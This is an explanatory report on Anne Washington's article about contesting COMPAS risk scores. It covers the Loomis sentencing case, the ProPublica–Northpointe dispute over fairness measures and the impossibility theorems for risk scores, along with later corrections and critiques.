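# Anne L. Washington's "How to Argue with an Algorithm" and the COMPAS–ProPublica debate

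## The COMPAS score, the Loomis case and the question Washington asked

*How to Argue with an Algorithm* (2019), by Anne L. Washington, is an article in the *Colorado Technology Law Journal* about how a person can contest a computer program's prediction about them. The program is COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions), a commercial tool that scores people from 1 to 10 on their risk of reoffending, or recidivism. The article draws on two events from 2016. In May, the news organisation ProPublica reported that COMPAS was biased against Black defendants, which started a long argument among researchers about statistics. In July, the Wisconsin Supreme Court ruled in *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016) that a judge could consider a COMPAS score at sentencing, even though neither the judge nor the defendant could find out how the program had calculated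 it.

Washington is a computer scientist and librarian. She was an assistant professor of data policy at New York University when she wrote the article and is now at Duke University. The article fills pages 131 to 160 of volume 17, issue 1, but its date is less certain. Its SSRN page is dated 4 February 2019 and lists it as accepted by the journal, while Washington's publication page at Duke gives 1 October 2017. The later date looks more likely, since she was still presenting the work under another title at a University of Colorado conference in February 2018. Her panel's slides appear in Silicon Flatirons' *Algorithmic Accountability* (2018).

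### How COMPAS arrives at a score

Northpointe, which later renamed itself equivant, developed COMPAS to help corrections departments decide how closely to supervise people and which programmes to offer them. COMPAS uses information from a person's criminal file and from a questionnaire, which the person fills in or an interviewer completes. Freeman (2016), in *Algorithmic Injustice*, a law-journal note on the Loomis case, reports that the questionnaire has 137 items, under headings such as "Criminal History", "Family Criminality", "Residence/Stability" and "Anger". The person answers some items with facts and others by indicating how strongly they agree with a statement.

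COMPAS does not use most of those answers to calculate the risk score. It uses them for its "needs" scales, which describe problems a programme might help with, such as employment or housing. Equivant's *Official Response to Science Advances*, a reply to a January 2018 journal article, says that the risk assessment has only six inputs. An input here seems to be more than a single question, because Northpointe's own *Practitioners Guide to COMPAS* (2012) lists 25 items for the general recidivism score and 28 for the violent recidivism score.

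The calculation itself is a weighted sum. *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring*, an article in the *Harvard Data Science Review*, gives the general form of the violent recidivism score, in which each w is a weight:

violent risk = −w₁ · f(age) − w₂ · g(age at first arrest) + w₃ · (history of violence) + w₄ · (vocational and educational problems) + w₅ · (history of noncompliance)

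The score is higher for people who are young, were first arrested at an early age, have a violent record, have had trouble with work or school, or have broken the rules of supervision before. The functions f and g, which transform the two ages before the program weights them, are proprietary. Northpointe also treats the weights as a trade secret, so outsiders can learn roughly which factors go into the score but not how much each one counts.

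The raw sum means little by itself, so the program ranks it against a comparison group of people whom agencies assessed earlier, which Northpointe calls a norm group. The group is divided into ten parts of roughly equal size. A score of 1 puts the person in the lowest tenth and a 10 in the highest. Scores of 1 to 4 count as low risk, 5 to 7 as medium and 8 to 10 as high. In the general-purpose comparison group that Northpointe described in 2012, a raw general recidivism score of −0.4 or less was low and anything above 0.2 was high.

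So a 4 means that about 60 percent of the comparison group look riskier than this person and about 30 percent look less risky, not that the person has a 40 percent chance of reoffending. The same person, with the same answers, can get a different score if the group changes. Northpointe warned its customers that if the group consists of very violent people, a low score for violence need not indicate low risk.

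*Comparison of CORE Norm Groups*, an undated draft obtained through a public-records request, shows that Wisconsin had been ranking people's scores against 7,381 assessments from 2004 and 2005 in New York, Michigan, Ohio, Georgia, Wyoming and California. Compared with this group, people under community supervision in Wisconsin tended to score lower, and people in its prisons tended to score higher. The draft recommends ranking future cases against Wisconsin's own population.

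### State v. Loomis

In early 2013 prosecutors in La Crosse, Wisconsin, charged Eric Loomis with five counts connected with a drive-by shooting in which they believed he had been the driver. Loomis denied any part in the shooting and said he had driven the car only afterwards. He pleaded guilty to the two lesser charges of attempting to flee a traffic officer and operating a vehicle without its owner's consent. Under the plea agreement the prosecution dropped the other counts but had them "read in", which allowed the judge to consider them at sentencing.

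The judge ordered a presentence investigation report, the background report on a convicted person that a judge reads before sentencing. It came with a COMPAS assessment that had three bars, for pretrial risk, general recidivism and violent recidivism. Loomis scored high on all three. The report also included a caution from the Department of Corrections that risk scores were not meant to determine how severe a sentence should be or whether a person should go to prison.

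The prosecutor nevertheless offered the scores as factors in "determining the appropriate sentence". The judge told Loomis that COMPAS had identified him as a high risk to the community, then ruled out probation because of the seriousness of the crime, his history, his record on supervision and the risk assessment. The two consecutive sentences totaled six years of confinement followed by five years of extended supervision. The maximum was seventeen and a half years.

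Loomis asked for a new sentencing hearing. His expert witness, David Thompson, testified that COMPAS was not designed for decisions about incarceration and that the court did not know whether the tool had compared Loomis with people from Wisconsin, New York or California. The judge refused the request and added that he would have imposed the same sentence without the score. Loomis appealed, and the state's court of appeals passed the case up to the Wisconsin Supreme Court.

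Loomis argued that using the score violated his right to due process, the constitutional guarantee of fair procedure, on three grounds. He could not check whether the score was accurate because Northpointe kept its method secret. The score described a group, but he was entitled to a sentence based on him as an individual. The score also took his gender into account.

The justices accepted much of the premise of Loomis's argument for an individualized sentence, agreeing that COMPAS can identify groups of high-risk offenders but not a particular high-risk person. The Department of Corrections itself had noted that someone who is young and unemployed, was first arrested at an early age and has a history of failing on supervision will get a medium or high score for violence even if they have never committed a violent offence. The court acknowledged that there would have been a due process problem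 if the score had decided the sentence, but in its view, using the score as one factor among several simply gave the judge more information.

The dispute over gender showed how little anyone in the courtroom knew about how COMPAS worked. Loomis argued that it counted being male as a risk factor. The State replied that the program treated men and women alike and then ranked each person against others of the same sex. Northpointe's 2012 guide supports the State at least on the ranking, because its default comparison group is single-sex. A man and a woman with identical raw scores could therefore get different scores out of 10. The justices did not settle the point. They reasoned that men reoffend more often than women, so a tool that ignored gender would misclassify both, and that Loomis had not proved the judge relied on his gender. He had not brought an equal protection claim, which might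 have been harder to answer.

The court upheld the sentence in July 2016 without a dissent, and restricted the use of the score in future cases. A judge may consider it when diverting low-risk people from prison, when assessing whether someone can live safely under supervision in the community, and when setting the terms of that supervision. A judge may not use it to decide whether a person goes to prison or how severe the sentence will be, may not treat it as the deciding factor on supervision, and must give other reasons that independently support the sentence. Any presentence report with a COMPAS score must also list these limits and warn the judge that:

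- the company has invoked its proprietary rights to withhold how it weighs the factors and determines the scores;
- the scores rest on group data and cannot single out a high-risk individual;
- some studies have raised questions about whether the scores disproportionately rate minority offenders as higher risk;
- the tool compares defendants with a national sample, nobody has yet completed a study to validate it on a Wisconsin population, and its users must keep re-checking it as populations change;
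- COMPAS was meant for the corrections department's decisions about treatment, supervision and parole, not for sentencing.

These limits are hard to reconcile with what happened in La Crosse, where the judge named the score among his reasons for ruling out probation. The justices relied on his later assurance that the score had made no difference. Loomis's lawyer had also conceded that he would not be challenging the same sentence if the judge had never mentioned COMPAS, so this was a poor case for showing that a secret score had done harm.

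Two justices wrote separately. Chief Justice Patience Roggensack wrote to clarify that judges may "consider" COMPAS but may not "rely" on it. Justice Shirley Abrahamson criticized the court for turning down Northpointe's request to file a brief, even though it had repeatedly asked both sides how COMPAS worked and had got few answers. "The court needed all the help it could get," she wrote. She would have required sentencing judges to set out the tool's strengths and weaknesses on the record.

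Commentators doubted that the warnings would do much. *State v. Loomis*, a comment in the *Harvard Law Review*, argues that a judge who learns that studies have "raised questions" still doesn't know how much to discount the score. The comment also points to anchoring, people's tendency to make judgments closer to a number they have seen, even when that number is weak evidence. A judge could therefore read all five warnings and still impose a longer sentence because of the score. On 26 June 2017, the US Supreme Court declined to hear Loomis's case. This left the Wisconsin decision standing but was not a ruling on the merits.

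### Checking the data and checking the calculation

Washington objects to how the court answered Loomis's complaint about secrecy. Loomis had based that complaint on two earlier cases. In Gardner v. Florida (1977), the US Supreme Court set aside a death sentence that rested partly on a presentence report the defence had never seen. In State v. Skaff (1989), Wisconsin's court of appeals extended the principle to lesser penalties. According to the Wisconsin Legislature's annotated statutes, Skaff established a right to read the presentence report before sentencing. The reasoning was that nobody is better placed than the defendant to refute, explain or supplement a report that is wrong or incomplete.

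Loomis applied this to his COMPAS score. He argued that he was the person best placed to correct it, but he had only a bar chart, which did not show how the program had weighed the facts of his life.

The Wisconsin Supreme Court kept the principle from Skaff and found that it had already been met in Loomis's case. Loomis had seen the same assessment as the judge. According to Northpointe, the scores depended largely on criminal history, and the assessment listed 21 questions with the answers recorded for him, such as twelve previous arrests and four new charges or arrests while on probation. He could check those answers and argue that other facts about him showed the score to be wrong.

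To judge whether COMPAS worked well, the justices turned to studies they admitted they could not evaluate. New York had found its accuracy satisfactory. A 2007 review for California's corrections department had found no sound evidence that it predicted reoffending among the state's inmates. A 2010 study for the same department judged it reliable overall, although the violence scale fell short of the usual standard. The court responded to this mixed record with the list of warnings.

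Washington asks, "Was the court correct about how to argue with an algorithm?" She answers that it was not, because the justices "ignored the computational procedures that processed the data within the algorithm". She argues that how a program calculates matters as much as the quality of its inputs. She had raised the same objection in her 2018 slides for Silicon Flatirons, where she quoted the Skaff principle and asked what happens to it when an algorithm produces the report.

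*Can You Win an Argument With an Algorithm?*, Vogeler's summary for the legal website FindLaw, reduces Washington's point to "garbage in, garbage out", which is closer to the court's position than to hers. Suppose the assessment had given Loomis twelve arrests when the true number was nine. He could have had the entry corrected. But he could not have known how much difference the correction made, because that depends on the weights, or whether it would have lowered his score from 8 to 7, because that depends on the comparison group. If all 21 answers were right, there was nothing else he could check.

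The court also suggested that Loomis point to facts that contradicted the score. Defence lawyers often make such arguments, and they can help, but they are weaker when the formula is secret. If a lawyer stresses a client's steady job, neither the lawyer nor the judge can tell whether the score already reflects it.

Washington faults the decision and also sets out to supply arguments that a due process claim could use. She writes that legal scholars had overlooked the question of how to frame a courtroom debate about an algorithm's prediction. She calls her approach "data science reasoning", which means disputing a prediction by reference to how the technology works. She derives some of her arguments from the organisations that buy and run COMPAS, and the rest from the researchers who had been arguing over ProPublica's data since 2016.

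## What ProPublica and Northpointe measured, and why both tests could not be met

ProPublica and Northpointe argued over records from Broward County, Florida, where judges use COMPAS scores to help decide whether to hold a defendant in jail before trial. ProPublica called the scores biased in *Machine Bias* (2016), by Angwin, Larson and colleagues, and Northpointe replied that they were equally fair to Black and white defendants. Northpointe used ProPublica's data, and the two sides largely agreed on the numbers but disagreed about which ones would show bias. Researchers soon proved that no realistic risk score could have passed both sides' tests in Broward County.

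### ProPublica's data and its test

ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes the method. The journalists chose Broward County because it is large, uses COMPAS before trial and is in a state with strong open-records laws. The sheriff's office gave them the scores of all 18,610 people assessed in 2013 and 2014, and they kept the 11,757 assessed before trial. To see who was arrested again, they downloaded about 80,000 criminal records, dated up to 1 April 2016, from the county clerk's website and matched them to the scores by name and date of birth. A check of 400 random cases found errors in 3.75 percent.

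ProPublica followed Northpointe's own guide in deciding what counted as reoffending and what counted as a prediction of it. The guide describes the score as a prediction of a new misdemeanor or felony within two years, so ProPublica counted new arrests within two years. It left out traffic tickets, some municipal violations, arrests for missing a court date and charges for crimes that predated the assessment. According to the guide, supervision agencies take more interest in medium and high scores than in low ones, so ProPublica treated every score of 5 or more as "higher risk".

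This left 7,214 people whom the journalists believed they could follow for two years, among them 3,696 Black and 2,454 white defendants:

| | COMPAS score low (1–4) | COMPAS score higher (5–10) |
|---|---|---|
| Black, did not reoffend | 990 | 805 |
| Black, reoffended | 532 | 1,369 |
| White, did not reoffend | 1,139 | 349 |
| White, reoffended | 461 | 505 |

ProPublica read this table along the rows. Of the 1,795 Black defendants who did not reoffend, 805 had a higher-risk score, a false positive rate of 45 percent. For white defendants, the rate was 349 out of 1,488, or 23 percent. The false negative rate, which is the share of people who did reoffend but had a low score, was higher for white defendants (48 percent) than for Black defendants (28 percent). A tool has error-rate balance if each of these rates is the same for every group, which was far from true of COMPAS.

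The score still fails this test if the cutoff for higher risk is raised from 5, which some critics thought was too low, to 8. ProPublica tried the higher cutoff and got false positive rates of 16 percent for Black defendants and 5 percent for white defendants, so the ratio between them grew from about two to about three.

Longer criminal records explain part of the gap. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, found that among people who had not reoffended, the odds of a higher-risk score were 2.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white ones. The odds were still 1.72 times as high after she adjusted for age, gender, number of prior offences and the seriousness of the charge.

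### Northpointe's reply

Northpointe answered in July 2016 with a 37-page critique by William Dieterich, Christina Mendoza and Tim Brennan. The company mainly objected that ProPublica had neglected the base rate, the share of each group that reoffends. In ProPublica's data this was 51 percent for Black defendants and 39 percent for white defendants. If one group reoffends more often, more of its members will have characteristics associated with reoffending, including many who never reoffend. An accurate tool will give those people high scores too. Green (2022), in *Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness*, quotes the company describing the unequal error rates as "a natural consequence of using unbiased scoring rules" for groups with different distributions of scores.

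The company's own test is calculated down the columns of the table. It measures the share of people with a higher-risk score who went on to reoffend, known as the positive predictive value (PPV). The PPV was 63 percent for Black defendants and 59 percent for white defendants, so 37 percent and 41 percent, respectively, did not reoffend. A tool has predictive parity if the PPV is the same for every group. COMPAS came close, and the small difference did not disadvantage Black defendants.

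Reoffending rates differed slightly more among defendants with low scores, at 35 percent for Black defendants and 29 percent for white defendants. But Chouldechova checked every score from 1 to 10 and found that each corresponded to roughly the same chance of reoffending for both races, a property called calibration. She also found that COMPAS met predictive parity at any cutoff of 5 or higher.

Suppose a score of 7 meant a 50 percent chance of reoffending for a white defendant and 65 percent for a Black one. A judge who knew that would have a reason to treat two people with the same score differently because of their race. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) make this argument for calibration in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*. They regard calibration as crucial for a risk tool, though they go on to prove that it limits which other fairness conditions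 the tool can meet.

ProPublica published two replies the same month, according to its *July 2016 Archive*, and stood by its conclusions. In its *Technical Response to Northpointe*, ProPublica denied that its journalists had ignored base rates and said that they had accounted for the difference statistically. They had run a regression that adjusted for later reoffending, criminal history, age and gender, and Black defendants were still 45 percent more likely to get a higher-risk score. This doesn't really answer Northpointe, because adjusting for later reoffending means comparing people who turned out the same way, which repeats ProPublica's test with more controls.

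ProPublica explained the stakes better in the more general of its two replies. It quoted one person who said that a score might be unbiased from the sentencer's perspective but biased from the defendant's. It also quoted Danielle Citron, then a law professor at the University of Maryland, who said that due process exists to stop people from being falsely accused.

Patty and Penn (2023) later formalized this difference of perspective in *Algorithmic Fairness with Feedback*. They assume that a decision has two possible outcomes and that members of both groups want the same things. Error-rate balance then corresponds to nobody wanting to switch groups before being assessed, and predictive parity to nobody wanting to switch after learning their result. Before the assessment, a Black defendant in Broward County who was not going to reoffend had reason to wish that COMPAS would treat him as it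 treated white defendants, because his chance of a higher-risk score would have dropped from 45 to 23 percent. Once he had his score, switching groups would have changed little about the likelihood of reoffending it implied.

### Why the tests conflict

Chouldechova showed that a single equation connects the two sides' measures. Write p for the base rate, FPR for the false positive rate and FNR for the false negative rate:

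FPR = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × (1 − FNR)

It follows from counting the predictions for a group of N people, of whom pN reoffend. The tool gives a higher-risk score to a share 1 − FNR of these reoffenders, so it makes pN(1 − FNR) correct higher-risk predictions. For every correct one, there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones, so the number of false positives is pN(1 − FNR)(1 − PPV)/PPV. Dividing this by the (1 − p)N people who do not reoffend gives the false positive rate.

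ProPublica's figures go in like this:

- Black defendants: 1.059 × 0.588 × 0.720 = 0.448
- White defendants: 0.649 × 0.691 × 0.523 = 0.235

The results had to match ProPublica's 45 and 23 percent because the equation only rearranges definitions, but its separate factors help explain the gap. The false positive rate for Black defendants was 1.91 times the rate for white defendants. The difference in base rates alone would have made it 1.63 times as high. The lower false negative rate among Black defendants multiplies this by 1.38, and their slightly higher PPV multiplies it by 0.85. So Northpointe was right that base rates drive much of the gap, but COMPAS also missed a much smaller share of Black reoffenders than of white ones, which widened it. According to Chouldechova, when a tool has predictive parity, the group with the higher base rate should generally have a higher false positive rate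 and a lower false negative rate.

In an invented example that isolates the effect of the base rate, a tool assesses two groups of 3,000 people each. It works equally well for both by Northpointe's standard, with a PPV of 0.6. It misses the same share of reoffenders in each group, a false negative rate of 0.35. The only difference is that half of group A reoffends, compared with 40 percent of group B.

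| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffend | 1,500 | 1,200 |
| Reoffend and have a higher-risk score | 975 | 780 |
| All people with a higher-risk score | 1,625 | 1,300 |
| Higher-risk score but do not reoffend | 650 | 520 |
| Do not reoffend | 1,500 | 1,800 |
| False positive rate | 43% | 29% |

Group A has more false positives and fewer people who will never reoffend, so a non-reoffender in group A is 1.5 times as likely to get a higher-risk score as one in group B. This happens even though nobody has treated group A's members more harshly or weighed their answers differently.

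A designer can still choose which measures differ between the groups. One option is to keep the PPVs equal and make the false positive rates match. But Chouldechova calculated that lowering the false positive rate for Black defendants in Broward County to the white rate this way would mean giving low scores to around 70 percent of the Black defendants who go on to reoffend, up from 28 percent. She thinks it may be better, at least in some cases, to give up predictive parity, for instance by setting the line for "higher risk" at a different score for each group. Allowing even a small difference in PPV gives the designer much more room to bring the error rates together. However, Green points out that openly holding Black defendants to a different threshold would in many instances break US law against treating people differently by race.

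### The theorem for scores

Chouldechova's result concerns a yes-or-no label, higher risk or not. Kleinberg and colleagues proved a related result for tools that assign each person a probability. They set out three conditions:

- *Calibration within groups:* of the people in each group to whom the tool assigns a 30 percent chance, 30 percent reoffend, and likewise for every other score.
- *Balance for the negative class:* people who do not reoffend have the same average score in both groups.
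- *Balance for the positive class:* people who do reoffend have the same average score in both groups.

Northpointe and its defenders tested something close to calibration, and the two balance conditions generalize ProPublica's comparison of error rates. The theorem is that a tool can meet all three conditions only if the groups have equal base rates or the tool predicts perfectly.

The core of the proof is short. Let x be the average score of people who do not reoffend and y the average score of those who do. Calibration makes the average score of a whole group equal to its base rate p, so (1 − p)x + py = p. The balance conditions require x and y to be the same in both groups. With base rates of 0.5 and 0.4, this gives two equations:

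0.5x + 0.5y = 0.5

0.6x + 0.4y = 0.4

Their only solution is x = 0 and y = 1, so everyone who won't reoffend gets a score of zero and everyone who will gets a score of one. If the base rates are equal, the two equations are the same and have many solutions. One is to give everybody the same score, which meets all three fairness conditions but is useless for telling who will reoffend.

Kleinberg and colleagues also showed that a tool can nearly meet all three conditions only if base rates are nearly equal across groups or its predictions are nearly perfect. This holds however the scores are produced, so a panel of judges estimating probabilities by hand would face the same limit.

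The two results differ because a score can be calibrated without having predictive parity at a particular cut-off. Patty and Penn cite Lazar Reich and Vijaykumar (2021), who show that with good enough data on both groups, scores can stay calibrated while the decisions based on them have equal error rates. Chouldechova's equation still applies to those decisions, so their PPVs will differ when the groups' base rates are unequal.

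Washington used the theorem in her 2018 slides for Silicon Flatirons, under the heading "Fairness requires interpretation". She summarized Kleinberg and colleagues' finding as "No mathematical ideal choice". They had declined to recommend how anyone should resolve such conflicts. Washington concluded that people have to interpret the results because, as she wrote on another slide, analytics does not provide "an answer".

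This seems right, but the choice isn't arbitrary, because a lot depends on what happens to people with high scores. Chouldechova considered a simple policy in which everyone with a higher-risk score gets the maximum penalty and everyone else gets the minimum. Among people who do not reoffend, the groups' average penalties differ by the gap between the two penalties multiplied by the gap between the false positive rates. With ProPublica's rates and penalties of zero and twelve months in jail, Black defendants who would not have reoffended would serve about two and a half months more on average than white defendants who would not have. If a high score leads to a place on a training programme, a false positive may even be a benefit. The case for ProPublica's test is therefore much stronger when a court uses the score to jail people.

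### The error in ProPublica's data

ProPublica's data contained a mistake that researchers using it missed for three years. Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, found it by plotting the dates on which people were assessed. The criminal records ended on 1 April 2016, so nobody assessed after 1 April 2014 had a full two years of follow-up. ProPublica dropped the people assessed after that date who had not reoffended, but kept 998 who had. This raised the overall two-year recidivism rate in the data from 36.2 percent to 45.1 percent.

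| | Black, published | Black, corrected | White, published | White, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 51% | 43% | 39% | 30% |
| PPV | 63% | 55% | 59% | 49% |
| False positive rate | 45% | 45% | 23% | 23% |
| False negative rate | 28% | 28% | 48% | 49% |

ProPublica's main finding still holds. The false positive rates did not change, because they depend only on people who did not reoffend, and ProPublica had handled those people correctly. The false negative rates barely changed, because the extra reoffenders had much the same mix of scores as the others.

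The correction weakened Northpointe's figures more than ProPublica's, and Northpointe had also missed the error. In the corrected data, about half of the white defendants with a higher-risk score did not reoffend, compared with 45 percent of the Black defendants with such a score. The gap in PPV grew from four points to six, so COMPAS was somewhat further from predictive parity than either side had thought. The tests still conflict because the base rates remain 13 points apart.

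All these figures count arrests, and many crimes never lead to one, a problem that Barenstein's correction of the dates cannot fix. Chouldechova cites FBI statistics for 2015 in which police cleared 46 percent of violent crimes and 19.4 percent of property crimes. Some of the people in the "did not reoffend" rows probably did reoffend. If police are also more likely to catch reoffenders of one race than the other, the base rates are skewed, and so is every measure that either side calculated.

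### Green's way out

Green accepts the mathematics but thinks people have drawn too pessimistic a conclusion from it. In his view, the conflict looks unavoidable only because researchers judge fairness at a single decision point, such as a judge's decision whether to detain someone, and treat everything before and after it as fixed.

Green's best argument concerns a tool that makes no mistakes. On Barenstein's corrected figures, it would label 43 percent of Black defendants and 30 percent of white defendants as future reoffenders, and if judges acted on those labels, they would jail Black defendants at a higher rate. Green attributes the difference in reoffending mainly to past and present discrimination, and holds that biased arrests do not fully explain it. If so, judges who relied on the tool would punish people for conditions that discrimination had created, even though the tool would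 pass both ProPublica's test and Northpointe's.

Green proposes two kinds of reform, adapted from legal and philosophical work on equality. The first would narrow the difference in base rates by improving access to education, welfare and housing, and by decriminalizing conduct that was outlawed to subjugate minorities. The second would make a high score less damaging by detaining fewer people, regardless of their risk, and by responding to risk with support. He reports that several jurisdictions stopped seeking pretrial detention for misdemeanors and non-violent felonies and saw no increase in reoffending.

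Both proposals are consistent with the theorem. Narrowing the difference in base rates moves a county towards one of the theorem's exceptions, and lowering the stakes makes the conflict matter less without removing it. Legislators and agencies would have to carry out both, which would take years. Green wants everyone to look beyond the individual decision, but a defendant at a hearing already has a score, and the judge must decide that day how to use it.

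## Washington's arguments for contesting a prediction

In her 2018 slides for Silicon Flatirons, Washington lists data science reasoning beside statistical and inductive reasoning, and describes an argument as connecting evidence and reasoning to support a claim. For instance, a defence lawyer might claim that a judge should give a COMPAS score of 8 little weight. The evidence would be a description of the people the program ranked the defendant against, and the reasoning would be that an 8 is only a rank among those people.

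Washington had been working on the idea since at least June 2017. In *Data Science Reasoning*, a talk at the research institute Data & Society, she argued that technology experts and policy makers have trouble discussing data science because they lack a common language (Washington, 2017). Lawyers and judges have the same trouble with a risk score.

### Fairness and explanation

Washington looked for usable arguments in the research that followed ProPublica's investigation. According to her slides, nearly 230 publications from May 2016 to December 2017 cited ProPublica's articles, its data or Northpointe's critique. In her article's abstract, she names three recurring themes in this debate: mathematical definitions of fairness, explainable interpretation of models, and the choice of comparison group.

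The count measures how widely the material spread, and much of the research has little to do with courts. Bao, Zhou and colleagues point out in *It's COMPASlicated* (2021) that researchers often use ProPublica's data merely to show that a new algorithm performs well, without accounting for the complexities of criminal justice. A lawyer would have to pick out the parts relevant to a client's score.

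On fairness, a lawyer could ask what share of the county's defendants who did not reoffend had received a high score, and whether that share differed by race. Because a tool can rarely meet every definition of fairness at once, the lawyer could also ask who decided which errors mattered more. Both questions are this report's examples, not Washington's. The answers would give the judge error rates to weigh, which is more useful than the Loomis court's warning that some studies have "raised questions". They would not show that a particular person's score was wrong.

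Research on explanation takes two approaches, and Washington's slides cite an example of each. Angelino and colleagues (2017) used a few if-then rules to build a model that could replace a tool like COMPAS. Tan and colleagues (2017) trained a transparent model to imitate a secret tool rather than replace it.

The first approach is much better for someone who wants to contest a score. *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring* gives an example of a rule list, though it does not recommend using it. The list predicts an arrest for men aged 19 or 20, for anyone aged 21 or 22 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. If a 22-year-old with two priors on file proves that one of them belongs to somebody else, anyone in the courtroom can see that the prediction changes from arrest to no arrest.

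COMPAS is secret, and Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020) warn in *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction* that imitations of it built on ProPublica's data may misrepresent it, because the data omit many of its inputs. For example, if younger people tend to give answers about work that indicate higher risk, an imitation may attribute to age an effect that comes from those answers.

For example, a lawyer could ask which answers, if different, would have taken the client out of the high-risk band. Washington herself asks in her slides, "What if the score conflicts with other indicators?" Next to this question, she quotes the standard Wisconsin's higher courts use to review sentences, under which a judge misuses the power to sentence by imposing a penalty "without the underpinnings of an explained judicial reasoning process".

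A lawyer could combine the question and the standard to argue that when a client's record looks mild but the score is a 9, a judge who relies on the score should be able to explain the discrepancy. No judge can do that if the formula is secret. But the argument will often fail in Wisconsin, because *Loomis* requires judges to give other reasons that independently support the sentence, and a judge who gives them has explained the sentence without having to explain the score.

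### One raw score and two comparison groups

The theme of comparison groups is the most useful to a defence lawyer. Washington writes that people "cannot conjecture how the algorithm ranked them" unless they know why it put them in a certain group and what criteria control the ranking. A lawyer can therefore ask why this was the right group for the defendant and how the program orders the people in it.

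An invented example shows how much can depend on the first question. The agency could rank the raw score from a defendant's answers against those of 1,000 people assessed in prison or 1,000 people assessed under supervision in the community, whose raw scores are generally lower. The defendant then finds a mistake in the record, and correcting it lowers the raw score slightly.

| | Prison group | Community group |
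|---|---|---|
| People with a lower raw score than the defendant | 340 | 760 |
| Score out of 10 | 4 (low) | 8 (high) |
| People with a lower raw score after the correction | 320 | 670 |
| Corrected score | 4 (low) | 7 (medium) |

The defendant falls in the fourth decile of one group and the eighth decile of the other. The answers, the weights and the defendant's actual chance of reoffending are the same in both columns, so checking the answers would not reveal why one report is labeled "low" and the other "high". The correction moves the defendant from high to medium when compared with one group and makes no difference with the other.

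Wisconsin's corrections department had to make this kind of choice. *Comparison of CORE Norm Groups*, its draft on replacing the multi-state norm group, considers 17,593 assessments from community supervision and 3,546 from prisons, made between July 2012 and August 2013. Prosecutors charged Loomis during that period, so the state was already collecting local data. His expert witness could not tell whether COMPAS had used such data. A person awaiting sentence doesn't clearly belong to either population, because the judge hasn't yet decided between prison and community supervision.

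A lawyer who hasn't seen the formula can still check roughly whether a comparison group suits the local population. If the group is suitable, each score from 1 to 10 should go to about a tenth of the people the agency assesses. New York's Division of Criminal Justice Services (DCJS) checked this for 16,303 people who began probation outside New York City in 2009, and each score went to about 10 percent of them. If a quarter of a county's defendants were getting 10s, the lawyer would have good reason to doubt that a 10 meant what the judge thought it meant. An even spread shows only that the ranking fits the population, not that people with higher scores reoffend more often. DCJS also tested whether they do and confirmed it.

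Lawyers may not know to ask about the ranking, because Northpointe seems to have stopped explaining it in its main guide. According to *Hiring Fairly in the Age of Algorithms* (2020), the legal scholar Leah Wisser found that the section on understanding a COMPAS score disappeared from the guide between 2012 and 2017.

### What the court sees and the defendant does not

Washington thinks that a court has an "interpretive advantage" over the person it is sentencing. Her slides show twelve people with a score under each, then replace one score with a question mark. The court has seen the other eleven, and a judge who has handled many cases has some idea of what a typical 8 looks like and might notice that this defendant doesn't resemble the others. The defendant has seen only one score. In Washington's words, the defence had "no ability to refute, supplement, or explain without comparative data",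 which echoes the Skaff principle that the defendant is best placed to do those things.

*Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring* quotes the law professor Brandon Garrett, who sees less of a difference between the judge and the defence. He writes that when the algorithm is a trade secret, the judge understands the calculation no better than the defence does. Both he and Washington can be right, since she is discussing the program's scores and he is discussing how it produces them. But the judge's advantage from seeing many scores is probably modest. The scores don't tell a judge how many of those people went on to reoffend, and a public defender with a heavy caseload will see plenty of scores too. The agency that keeps all the records has a much bigger advantage than either.

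Washington's remedy, under the heading "Judging the judge's scales", is open data. She lists two steps, "Verification with test data" and "Proof of verification with open data", and gives the Russian proverb "trust, but verify". Published records let a defendant check what a score of 8 usually means without relying on the court. A lawyer in Broward County could use ProPublica's files to look up the scores of people of the client's age with a similar record. If most of them had a 2 or a 3 and the client had an 8, the lawyer would have a reason to look for a mistake.

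Open data also lets outsiders correct one another, as Barenstein did when he found the error in ProPublica's two-year follow-up. But the Broward files cover one county and lack much of what goes into a score. When Rudin and colleagues tried to match the data to Northpointe's list of inputs, they had none of the 12 items on work and education or the 10 on substance abuse. The client's score of 8 might be correct because of those answers.

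### How specialists misjudged the formula

Rudin and colleagues used the Broward data to test Northpointe's description of COMPAS. The company's guide described the violence score as a weighted sum in which each additional year of age lowers the raw score by the same amount. To isolate the effect of age, the researchers looked at the lowest raw score at each age. The people with those scores should have nothing else raising them, such as a criminal record or an early first arrest. If the guide was right, these lowest scores would form a straight line when plotted against age.

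The researchers estimate that the raw violence score falls with age along a curve. Another year of age lowers the score by 0.205 for people under about 22, but by only 0.026 for people over about 48, so a year counts nearly eight times as much for the youngest defendants as for the oldest. The estimate is based on 92 people, and the researchers had to assume that those people's missing answers were also the least risky ones.

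This matters for ProPublica's regression, which found a racial gap in scores even after adjusting for age. The regression sorted people into three broad age bands, which hides how steeply scores change with age among the young. The median age at assessment was 27 for Black defendants and 33 for white ones, so some of the apparent effect of race may have been an effect of age. When Rudin and colleagues subtracted their estimate of the age effect and tried to predict the rest of the score, including race barely improved the predictions. They concluded that COMPAS depends on race weakly at most, after accounting for age and criminal history.

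They go too far in calling ProPublica's comparison of error rates invalid as well. Those rates involve no assumption about how COMPAS treats age, so the gap between them remains. The researchers do partly explain the gap, though. They tested a rule that predicts an arrest for everyone aged 24 or under and nobody else, and its false positive rate was about ten percentage points higher for Black defendants than for white ones, compared with about 21 points for COMPAS.

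Rudin and colleagues also suspect that COMPAS scores are often miscomputed. They found people with long, violent criminal records who had very low violence scores. One man, whom they call Brandon Jackel, scored 1 despite 22 arrests and 40 charges, including attempted armed robbery and battery on a police officer. According to Northpointe's guide, only the two age factors can lower a score, and the researchers found that age makes little difference among older people. They inferred that somebody had entered such records wrongly or left them out.

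The inference is plausible but unproven, as they partly acknowledge, because they can't tell whether the scores are errors without the formula. It also relies on the guide they had just shown to be incomplete.

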